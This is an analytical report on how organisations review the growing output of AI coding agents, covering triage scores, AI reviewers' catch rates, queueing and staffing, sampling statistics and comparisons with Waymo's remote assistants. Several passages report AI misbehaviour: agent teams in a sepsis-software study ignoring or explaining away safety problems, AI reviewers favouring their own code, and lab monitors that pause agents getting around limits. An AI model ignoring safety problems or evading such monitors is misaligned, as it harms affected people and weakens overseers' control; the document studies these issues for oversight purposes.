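Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, replied to Houck's article in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026). Laycock agrees that those benefits matter but thinks review is a poor way to get them, because it comes after the important decisions. Engineers would learn more by designing together and working in pairs, and automated tests could enforce the rules they agree on. People would then review code only in exceptional cases, such as when a change crosses a security boundary, could do widespread damage or leaves the team unsure. Laycock also rejects using AI reviewers merely to speed up the old process.

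Claude Code users seem to scrutinise plans more closely than commands, which gives some support for moving judgement earlier. Houck's case for review as teaching also looks weaker if people who already know the code do most of the reviews, as they did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. But reviewing may still keep those people's knowledge up to date, and the code's authors can learn from their comments.

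But pairing and design sessions also take experienced people's time. They ease a shortage only if an hour of design prevents more trouble than an hour of review would catch, and neither Laycock nor Houck gives a measurement of this. Adams and colleagues say the loss of shared knowledge at Meta is small so far because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people typically review, but they warn that the loss could grow as RADAR covers more code.

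Whether most code changes needed a reviewer depends on what counts as needing one. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that only about 5% of code changes at Amazon's Prime Video have historically caused incidents. Some of the other 95% may also have needed a reviewer, who fixed them before they could cause one. At Meta, 59% of the changes from its runbook agent merged without human revisions. By that measure most needed no help, but a substantial minority did, even though the agent was doing narrow maintenance jobs. Some of those revisions may have concerned style.

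Houck and Laycock both want people to concentrate on the changes that matter, but in practice they disagree, largely about the default. RADAR sends a change to a person unless it passes every check, while Laycock's rule lets a change go ahead unless there is a reason to look. Laycock's rule saves more time, but it depends on teams knowing when to be unsure. RADAR's default seems safer for agents' work, because participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually confident even when they had missed a hidden defect.

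### When triage can work

A risk score that helps direct reviewers to the riskiest work may still be too unreliable to decide what they can skip. Prime Video's model, which predicts which changes are too risky to release during live events, caught 78.8% of the bad changes in a test on 2024 data. If people reviewed only the changes it flagged, the other 21.2% of bad changes would go through unreviewed. Before relying on the model, the team plans to run it during live events without using it to make decisions, then compare its predictions with what happened. Any organisation could run the same kind of test while people are still reviewing everything.

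A score must also keep the same meaning when the software or the site changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, an older version of the software used in Sweden gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 working sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset its threshold. For code, a new version of the agent could change what a score means, just as a new version of the scoring model can, so the score should be tested again after either change.

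Triage suits work whose mistakes are easy to undo. A team can restore code it wrongly deleted as unused, but it can't take back leaked customer data. Meta's risk score was trained on recorded incidents, so it is least reliable for damage that nobody recorded, such as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

Reviewers must also use the time they save to examine the riskier changes, or triage only reduces the amount of review. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR helps with this, but they don't report whether people at Meta now review risky changes for longer. The trial by Paraspatki and colleagues suggests that reviewers engage more closely with risky changes when they are directed to them.

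People need to keep checking a random sample of the changes scored as safe, because reviewing only the flagged changes won't show what the scoring misses. If reviewers instead pick changes that look suspicious, they will learn little about the rest. The sampled changes should arrive in the normal queue without their scores, because a reviewer who knows that a change scored as safe will probably read it less carefully. How many to check depends on how rare the faults are. Meta already reviews some human-written changes after they merge, and it could do the same for a random share of its agents' changes.

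## Can AI reviewers replace the missing human ones?

When triage still leaves more work than people can review, an organisation can give the rest to an AI reviewer. These tools cost less than an engineer's time and find faults that people overlook. But in a test published in November 2026, even the best AI code reviewers missed about two-thirds of known defects, and an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent whose work it checks. AI review is therefore a poor replacement for careful human review, though it is useful alongside it. It can still be a large improvement over no review or approval out of habit.

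### Adviser, filter or sole approver

An AI reviewer can advise a person who makes the decision, filter what people see, or approve work by itself. The choice matters most when the AI reviewer misses a fault:

| Use | What people decide | If the AI reviewer misses a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Every item | A person may still catch it |
| Filter | Only the items it flags | Nobody sees it |
| Sole approver | Nothing, unless it refers an item to them | Nobody sees it |

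Anthropic's Code Review advises the person who approves a change. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a team of agents looks for bugs in each pull request, filters out false positives and posts the remaining bugs as comments, but only a person can approve the change. OpenAI's filter for agents on long tasks follows an agent's whole run and can pause it if the agent seems to be getting around a limit. The user then decides whether the agent continues. Codex's Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode give approval without a person, as does RADAR's AI reviewer for many changes at Meta.

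Only an AI reviewer that is the sole approver removes the person by design, but one that advises can have the same effect if people defer to it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 207 GitHub projects through 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, from before their first AI reviewer until after they had adopted agents. When an agent commented first or several agents took part, the agents did the inspecting in 75% to 95% of cases. They posted a summary of the change, and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. That person had apparently tried to reproduce the bug, but they approved the fix without seeing it work.

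In two of the three groups of projects, these agent-led reviews reached decisions faster than reviews by people alone. They also showed more warning signs of poor review, but most of the increase came from one sign, which is that the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. A tool that reviews every pull request triggers that sign automatically, so the increase doesn't show that agent-led reviews missed more faults.

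### How many faults AI reviewers catch

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI code reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a defect that the project later fixed, and the researchers counted how often a reviewer's comments identified it. The best systems caught about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial product in the test, caught 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful in some way.

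These figures aren't comparable with a human catch rate, because every defect had already got past whatever review the project gave it. A tool that finds a third of what people let through would be a valuable second check. The test could overstate the tools' ability, though. The defects and their fixes had long been public, so the models may have been trained on them, and the test left out defects that a language model classified as impossible to infer from the code. But the strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, was about a year old when the results came out, so current AI reviewers probably catch more.

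In the earlier example, where reviewers had time for only 40 of 54 daily changes, 2.6 faults a day got through. If an AI reviewer also read all 54 changes and caught a third of those faults, about 1.7 a day would get through. It would have to catch 54% of the 2.6 to bring the number back to 1.2 a day, the level before the volume rose.

This assumes that people keep reading their 40 changes as carefully as before. If they read less carefully because the AI reviewer had already checked the changes, and their catch rate fell from 70% to below about 38%, more faults would get through than before the organisation had an AI reviewer.

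Human review is still worth paying for after an AI review, though the price of AI review makes it tempting to drop the human. Anthropic's tool costs $15 to $25 per review on average, compared with the $50 of reviewer time in the example where one change in 100 has a $20,000 fault. If the tool catches a third of faults, it saves about $67 on a change that nobody else reads, but only $20 on a change that a careful person also reads. A manager might conclude from this difference that the tool belongs where there are no people, but adding a human review after the AI review saves a further $93 or so for its $50.

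### How many comments are worth acting on

False alarms use up the time that an AI reviewer is supposed to save. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers adopted suggested code in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. OpenAI's figures for its own code reviewer come from *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

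| Reviewer | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, open-source projects | Code suggestions adopted | 56.5% |
| AI agents, same projects | Code suggestions adopted | 16.6% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on people's code | Comments that led to a change | 53% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, on Codex's code | Comments that led to a change | 46% |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |

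Developers in the open-source projects adopted a much smaller share of the agents' suggestions than of the people's, but the agents made 88,011 suggestions and the people only 25,673. Developers therefore adopted about 14,600 suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. They didn't use some 73,400 of the agents' suggestions, compared with 11,200 of the people's. Some of the unused suggestions still helped. In a sample that developers had replied to, 28.7% were incorrect, but for another 24% the developer had chosen a different fix.

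OpenAI's reviewer raises fewer false alarms because its developers accepted a lower catch rate in exchange. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will stop using a noisy tool, so a comment is worth posting only if:

> chance it is right × cost it saves > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

That rule is sensible when the reviewer only advises, but it would be dangerous if the reviewer were the sole approver, because every fault it was unsure about and didn't report would go through.

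Anthropic's figure of under 1% depends on engineers marking bad findings as incorrect, and many may ignore them instead. InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026 the company had used the tool on most of its own pull requests for several months, and that the share with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The tool presumably wrote many of the additional comments, so the rise doesn't show that people were reading more closely. None of these shares can be used as a catch rate, as the results for Gemini Code Assist show.

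### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer helps only with the faults that the first one misses:

> share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, and 1% of faults get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. To detect the difference, an organisation would have to give both reviewers the same known faults and count how many both missed, because each reviewer tested separately would still miss 10%.

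An AI reviewer can also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. If a model misunderstands a request when writing the code, it may misunderstand it again when reviewing. In the open-source projects, agents started the review of agent-written code in only 928 conversations, but in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own code. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer also use the same underlying model.

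Trębacz and colleagues test for this problem by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex's code and on people's code. They conclude that it is similarly effective on both, but their figures show it doing slightly worse on Codex's code. Fewer of its comments there led to changes, and in a test on issues that people had already confirmed, it found a smaller share of the ones in Codex's code. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could Codex's bugs being harder to find.

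*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models favour their own output and that AI oversight weakens when the judge and the agent make related errors. A reviewer built on a different company's model may be a better check, though two models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

People and machines can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's trial, testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that auto mode let through. The overlap seems smaller in code review, since the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* found a third of the defects that human reviewers had missed.

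### Evidence that does not depend on the reviewer's judgement

One way around shared blind spots is to give the reviewer something it can check, such as a test result. Guo and colleagues examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source code. Of these, 101 were faulty, mostly because something was missing. In one case, the agent had to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false. It changed the code and added a test, but the code still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

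An older model, GPT-4.1, reviewed 122 of the attempts. With organised but unverified notes about each change, it caught 69% of the faulty changes but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When it received the results of the projects' official tests, it judged every change correctly. Those tests also defined which changes counted as faulty, so this mostly shows that the model could use a reliable answer when it had one.

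In practice, new code rarely comes with such tests, so Guo and colleagues built a system that wrote its own and sent unresolved cases to a small AI reviewer. The system caught 76% of the faulty changes but rejected 66% of the good ones. Of the changes that failed a generated test, 82% were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed one were good, barely more than the 26% of all changes that were good. Passing a generated test is therefore very weak evidence for letting an AI reviewer approve code.

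Who wrote the test also matters, because an agent can overlook the same case in both its code and its test. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short summary of the agent's work for human and AI reviewers. The summary would separate what the agent claimed from what its records show, and state whether each check came from the project or the agent. The researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers who get such a summary approve fewer faulty changes.

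### Why a team of agents may check less than one

Adding more AI reviewers may not help if none of them is responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

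Of the 100 synthetic patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to give up.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a developer can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability or its results on a different task.

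Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem they found, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Keeping to their assigned tasks left nobody in charge of the patients' safety, though developers often want agents to work this way because an agent that changes other agents' work can also do damage.

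Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and, in another version, giving the team a group chat. On the sepsis task, the only reliable remedy was to combine two measures. The manager first wrote down the safety requirements, and one coder then took responsibility for meeting them, with permission to change any file.

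The study used an artificial conflict between two goals and did not compare the teams with human reviewers. It is still a warning to any organisation that hopes to replace missing human reviewers with a chain of AI reviewers, each responsible for a small part of the work.

### How laboratories monitor their own agents

AI companies use AI monitors to look for misalignment in their own agents, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or the company wanted. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: activation probes (which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity), then an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

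AiNews reports that by March 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and sent about 1,000 conversations to people, none of them at the highest level of severity. Fewer than one in 10,000 runs therefore reached a person.

People could not have done this monitoring. Reading 10 million runs at one minute each would have taken nearly 200 people working full time for those five months. Reading 1,000 conversations at 15 minutes each would take one person about six weeks. The monitors therefore seem mostly to add checks that would not otherwise exist. But they also make it easier to justify letting agents run unwatched, and people then depend on the monitors to detect problems.

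The 1,000 conversations show how much the monitors flagged, but not how much they missed. To find that out, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The audits are better for finding unfamiliar problems, provided they include runs that no monitor flagged.

False alarms could also weaken human review in such a system. If OpenAI's monitor for long tasks pauses runs mostly by mistake, users may start resuming them without looking, much as they approved permission prompts.

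### What AI reviewers leave to people

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and on a larger scale than people can. He would keep human review for high-stakes changes, such as security-critical code in regulated systems, and for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The measured catch rates are too low to support such a strong claim, although they come from older models. None of these code review studies gave people and AI reviewers the same faulty changes, so hurried human reviewers may do no better.

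The claim about every goal is easier to dispute. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments in the 300 open-source projects suggested improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were about understanding it, often questions about why the author had made a change. An AI reviewer could ask such questions too, but the answers would do little to improve the team's understanding unless people read them.

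Someone also has to answer for the code once it is in use, and an AI reviewer's approval doesn't settle who that will be. In the survey of 239 practitioners mentioned earlier, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*).

Many agent-written changes have no independent human reviewer to replace. By some measures in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), most agent-written code is reviewed only by the person who ran the agent, or by nobody. For that code, an AI reviewer that catches only a third of the faults would still be an improvement, as long as the team doesn't treat a review without comments as proof that the code is sound.

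## How many reviewers are needed, and does hiring more help?

Organisations that want people to review agents' work need more reviewers than the average workload suggests, because work arrives unevenly and a team with no spare time soon falls behind. Hiring helps if the new people review more than they submit, but it works slowly because good reviewers have to know the code. Among other staffing practices, adding a reviewer to the riskiest changes is supported by a randomised trial, while the case for rotation and protected review time rests mostly on reasoning.

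### Why queues grow suddenly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

> average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The ten reviewers in the earlier example could review 40 changes a day, so their average depends on how close arrivals come to 40:

| Arrivals per day | Spare capacity per day | Average time |
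|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | An eighth of a day |
| 38 | 2 | Half a day |
| 39.5 | 0.5 | Two days |

Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by only 4% but the average time quadruples. At 40 arrivals the average never settles, and the queue tends to keep growing. A manager who has seen waits lengthen slowly for months may therefore get little warning before they become very long.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary randomly (with many short reviews and a few long ones), and that the workload stays steady long enough for the queue to settle. It also treats the team as one very fast reviewer. Modelling ten separate people adds about a sixth of a day to each figure. Waits would be longer if agents submitted work in batches and shorter if submissions were evenly spaced.

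The least realistic assumption may be that reviewers keep the same pace however long the queue gets. If they hurry, the queue can stay short because they are reading less.

Review teams therefore need spare capacity. The 13.5 reviewers calculated earlier for 54 changes a day would be enough only if the changes arrived evenly and each took exactly 15 minutes. With 14.5 reviewers, the formula gives an average delay of a quarter of a day. They would be idle for about 7% of their review time, which a manager might mistake for waste, but spare capacity also covers absences. If ten reviewers receive 38 changes a day and one goes on holiday, capacity falls to 36, and the queue grows by two changes a day until that person returns.

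### How many agents can one person supervise?

In the early 2000s, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula for how many robots one person could operate:

> fan-out = time a machine can run unattended / time each intervention takes + 1

A machine can be left unattended until its performance drops below an acceptable level. Suppose a coding agent can work for 27 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes three minutes. One person could then run ten agents, since nine can work while the person helps the tenth. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated robots, the benefit of adding more robots levelled off at about eight, though they expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

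Ten agents would keep the person busy every minute, so this works only if they ask for help one at a time. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, each agent waits about six minutes for its three minutes of help. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, distinguish this wait from the time an operator needs to respond to a new situation. Someone who switches between agents also has to remember what each one was doing, and if that takes another three minutes per intervention, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5.

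Reviewing the finished work takes additional time. If each 27-minute run ends in a change that takes 15 minutes to review, one person can keep up with only 2.8 agents, even without interruptions during the run. This number also depends on what performance is acceptable. A manager who tolerates more errors can justify giving each person more agents, even though neither the agents nor the people have improved.

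### One remote assistant for 43 driverless cars

Driverless taxis offer a real staffing ratio for comparison. Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote assistant in ambiguous situations. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, though some of the cars would have been off the road. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants have less than two minutes per ride on average.

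The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Differences in the job explain some of the gap with Waymo. The Chinese officers must be able to take control of a car in an emergency. Waymo's assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and they usually spend only seconds on a request.

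Waymo gave that description in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who also received letters from Aurora (2026) and five other driverless-vehicle companies. All seven refused to reveal how often their remote staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether one assistant for 43 cars is enough.

Waymo had too few human assistants available on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm the decision. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion, as Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

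Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Some of those stops may have had other causes, such as traffic. The cars eventually drove on in 96% of cases, but one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's emergency hotline, mostly on hold.

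If 70 assistants had helped only those 829 cars, there would have been one assistant for every 12 cars, more than three times the usual ratio. An average ratio is a poor guide when many machines need help for the same reason at the same time. Coding agents could cause a similar surge if a service they all use broke down. A waiting agent usually does less harm than a car blocking a junction, so a software team can more safely let its agents wait.

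Waymo responded by having its cars operate with less human help. It can now send instructions to the fleet during a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management told city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is good evidence that overloaded human checkers can lead a company to give machines more autonomy. Waymo did announce the change openly, and it may also be safe, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the December outage and will now be alerted to power cuts.

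Waymo also gave hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage, but it would not say when it would add capacity, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA). Its competitor Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and says it will offer fewer robotaxis, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre if necessary. Offering fewer robotaxis limits the number of requests, so the remaining cars get no additional autonomy.

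### How much reviewing developers do, and how much they want

Reviewing code takes longer than answering a car's request for help, and a single change may need several reviews. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix a problem, they had to review the whole change again because the agent might have altered something else. If half of all changes need one such fix, and the second review takes as long as the first, ten reviewers can finish about 27 changes a day instead of 40.

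The developers varied how carefully they reviewed code depending on its purpose. One read every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Estimates of review time made before AI agents were in use may also be too low. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61% of practitioners said they required more evidence to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one.

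Developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, according to earlier research that Houck cites. In a 40-hour week, that is about 34 minutes a day, enough for about two 15-minute reviews. If each person spent 34 minutes a day, reviewing 54 changes a day would take 24 people, with no slack. A company can ask developers to spend more time on review than they would like, but if it asks for twice as much, they may read less carefully.

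### When hiring shortens the queue

Hiring more engineers can make the shortage worse if they also use agents. Suppose the same ten people write and review the 54 changes, each submitting 5.4 a day with time to review four. An eleventh person who works the same way adds 5.4 changes and reviews four, so the backlog grows by another 1.4 a day. For the team to keep up, each engineer must spend at least 81 minutes a day on review instead of 60, however many such engineers the company hires. Hiring therefore helps only if the new people review more, relative to how much they write, than the existing team does. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study increased review labour partly by moving time away from coding, which requires no hiring.

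Even a dedicated reviewer may slow the team down at first. Suppose 38 changes arrive each day, and a new reviewer who can't yet work alone takes up half an hour of a colleague's daily review time. The team's capacity falls from 40 changes a day to 38, and the average wait, which had been half a day, keeps growing. Once the new reviewer can handle four changes a day, capacity rises to 44 and the average wait falls to a sixth of a day. Hiring works better before the queue is long, while the team can still spare time for training.

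Training can take months even for narrower work. Motional, another driverless-car company, trains its remote staff for about 60 days. A code reviewer has to learn how a particular system works and why its developers built it that way, which could easily take longer.

The need for familiarity with the code also splits one queue into many. If 38 changes arrive a day and any of ten reviewers can take any of them, a change takes about two-thirds of a day on average to get through review. If only one person knows each part of the code, each reviewer has a separate queue, receives 3.8 changes a day and can review four. The average time then rises to five days, with the same team and workload. If the reviewers form pairs who can cover for each other, it falls to about two and a half days.

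This could be a large problem, since people who already knew the code did most of the reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms. Adding a reviewer for one part of a system doesn't shorten the queue for another. Teaching a second person about each part may shorten waits more than hiring one more specialist. Waymo's assistants can share work more easily because they learn to answer types of request, and each returns to a common pool after helping a car.

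### The evidence for other staffing practices

The best evidence on adding reviewers is Meta's trial, in which an extra reviewer led to closer review of the riskiest changes but was not shown to reduce incidents. Assigning a second reviewer to every change would double the work, while assigning one to the riskiest 5% would add only about 5%. Most teams that are short of reviewers have the capacity only for the riskiest 5%.

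Splitting code into smaller pull requests doesn't reduce the number of lines to review, but it can make each decision easier. In an experiment with 385 developers, cited by Rahman and colleagues, people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Size and complexity are different, but smaller changes should usually be simpler to understand. Houck's company DX found that the median pull request grew by 64% as developers adopted AI. At 500 lines an hour, a 125-line change takes 15 minutes to read. If it grows by 64%, it takes almost 25 minutes, and ten reviewers who each read for an hour a day can handle only 24 changes a day instead of 40.

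**Limits on reading speed.** If a team still allows 15 minutes for the longer change, its reviewers have to read 820 lines an hour. The patent study indirectly supports a speed limit, since examiners with less time granted more applications. The right limit depends on the code, because a generated list is much quicker to check than a change to a payment system.

**Shorter sessions.** Attention can fade within half an hour in laboratory monitoring tasks, but driverless-car companies use very different schedules. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Neither published error rates that would show whether its schedule works. Code reviewers can stop and reread, so their best session length may be longer than the laboratory results suggest.

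Houck recommends setting aside protected time for review and spreading reviews beyond the same few experts. Protected time keeps deadlines for new code from crowding out review, but it can't guarantee that people read carefully. Spreading reviews teaches more people to do them, which shortens the experts' queues, though newcomers will be slower and may miss faults that an expert would catch. A team can reduce that risk by having an expert check a newcomer's first reviews.

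Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request before they handle real ones, and they recertify every six months. These requirements are sensible, but assistants still make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. Because Waymo does not publish how often its assistants are wrong, we can't tell from this incident how well the training works.

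Naming an owner should at least prevent the delays that Rahman and colleagues found when ownership was unclear. Srinivasan and colleagues found that giving one agent in an AI team responsibility for safety helped only when the team also had written requirements. People may respond differently, but an owner without the time or authority to fix a problem is unlikely to help much. The owner also needs a deputy, or work will stop during holidays.

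### Where will future reviewers come from?

Catalini and colleagues worry about the supply of expert reviewers. This worry applies to code because many reviewers learned to judge code by writing it. Some experienced developers already find agents' code hard to follow. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size took a long time, because the developer hadn't written the code.

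A company that stops hiring juniors might not notice the loss of reviewers for years. Suppose it has ten reviewers, loses a tenth of them each year, and needs three years to train a junior as a replacement. The juniors already in training keep the number at about ten for three years after hiring stops. It then falls to about seven over the next three, and juniors hired then would need another three years to become reviewers. The company could recruit experienced people from elsewhere, unless most other companies had also stopped training juniors.

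This outcome is not inevitable, since agents could help juniors learn by explaining unfamiliar code, and better agents may reduce the need for review. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect developers to become more like managers, with design and critique as their main skills, but say that final checks will still require technical intuition. It is not yet clear how much code people must write to develop that intuition.

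In the meantime, a company could have juniors write some code by hand and review agents' work alongside an experienced colleague, but this would take up reviewers' already scarce time. If three juniors each needed half an hour of a reviewer's time a day, the ten-person team could review 34 changes a day instead of 40.

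## How much can checking a sample reveal?

A team that is short of reviewers can let an agent's work proceed and check a random sample afterwards. Sampling quickly shows whether an agent often makes mistakes, but it can take thousands of checks to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. If reviewers overlook most faults, it takes many times more checks. A team that has calculated these numbers can write down how many clean checks an agent needs to gain more autonomy and what would make the agent lose it. Utah is trying something similar with an AI system that prescribes acne medicine.

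### The chance of finding a rare fault

Suppose a share p of an agent's actions are bad, and a reviewer who recognises every bad action checks n of them at random. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a harmless action, so:

> chance of finding at least one bad action = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one action in ten is bad, 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If one in 1,000 is bad, 100 checks have only about a 10% chance, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%.

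The total number of actions hardly affects what a sample reveals, provided the total is much larger than the sample. A company with 30,000 changes a day can do 3,000 checks by sampling a tenth of one day's work. The team with 54 changes a day would need 56 working days even if it checked every change, and about three years if it had time for only four checks a day. Small teams therefore can't learn much about rare faults from their own work, but they could pool their results with other teams that use the same agent for the same kind of job.

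### What a clean sample rules out

The same formula shows how common bad actions could still be when a sample contains none. If we set the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, to 5%, then p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Checks with no bad action found | Bad actions could still be as common as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
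| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. Finding one bad action raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n. A team that finds one bad action therefore needs about 4,700 checks, instead of 3,000, to rule out a rate above one in 1,000.

The checks must also include enough of the kind of action that matters. If reviewers check 3,000 actions, of which 2,990 read a file and ten deleted one, only ten of the checks test whether the agent deletes the right file. If all ten deletions were correct, the upper limit on the error rate for deletions is still 26%, slightly below the rule of three's estimate, which is too high for so few checks. Because deletions are so rare, the agent's overall record would look excellent even if one in four of them were wrong.

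### When the reviewer misses most faults

Reviewers overlook some bad actions, so the number of checks has to rise to make up for it:

> checks needed for 95% confidence ≈ 3 / (share of bad actions × catch rate)

The testers in Anthropic's trial caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate, the team would need about 22,000 checks instead of 3,000. If it stopped at 3,000, it would have only a one-in-three chance of noticing any bad action. If it found none, it might report that bad actions are rarer than one in 1,000, when the rate could be as high as about seven in 1,000.

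Someone auditing a few selected actions should catch more than a tester clicking through prompts while doing another job. The team would have to measure how much more, for example by planting test items.

Quick checks can still be worthwhile if the team knows what share of bad actions the checks miss. Suppose a 15-minute check catches 70% of bad actions. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 4,300 such checks, or 1,070 hours. Checks that catch only 13.6% could take less time in total if each took under three minutes. But no number of checks will reveal a kind of fault that reviewers never recognise.

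### More checks where the harm is greater

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on whatever the agent does most, which is usually harmless. Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups and checks a different share of each. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and reviewers have time for 200 checks:

| Type of action | Actions a day | Checks if purely random | Checks if stratified |
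|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data or changing shared systems | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Installing software or using the web | 900 | 18 | 50 |
| Editing project files | 9,000 | 180 | 50 |

If two of the 100 most dangerous actions are bad, the stratified sample includes both, while the purely random sample has about a 4% chance of including at least one.

To estimate the overall rate, the team has to scale the results from each group's sample up to the group's full size. Suppose reviewers find two bad actions in the first group, one in the second and none in the third. That is three in 200 checks, or 1.5%, but the checks were concentrated on the dangerous actions. In the second group, one bad action in 50 checks suggests 18 among all 900 actions. Adding the two from the first group gives an estimate of 20 bad actions in the day's 10,000, or 0.2%.

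The estimate of zero bad file edits is very uncertain, because finding none in 50 checks is still consistent with a rate of about 6%, or 540 bad edits a day. If the reviewers found none for 60 days, they would have made 3,000 checks, and the upper limit would be nine bad edits a day. Every group therefore needs a minimum number of random checks, including the one that seems safest.

Utah changed one of its pilots in a way that follows the same logic. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and at first a physician approves each renewal. Originally, the whole system could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The system covers nearly 200 medications, the office says, so the original 250 prescriptions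 might have included only one or two for many of them.

### Inspection that tightens and relaxes

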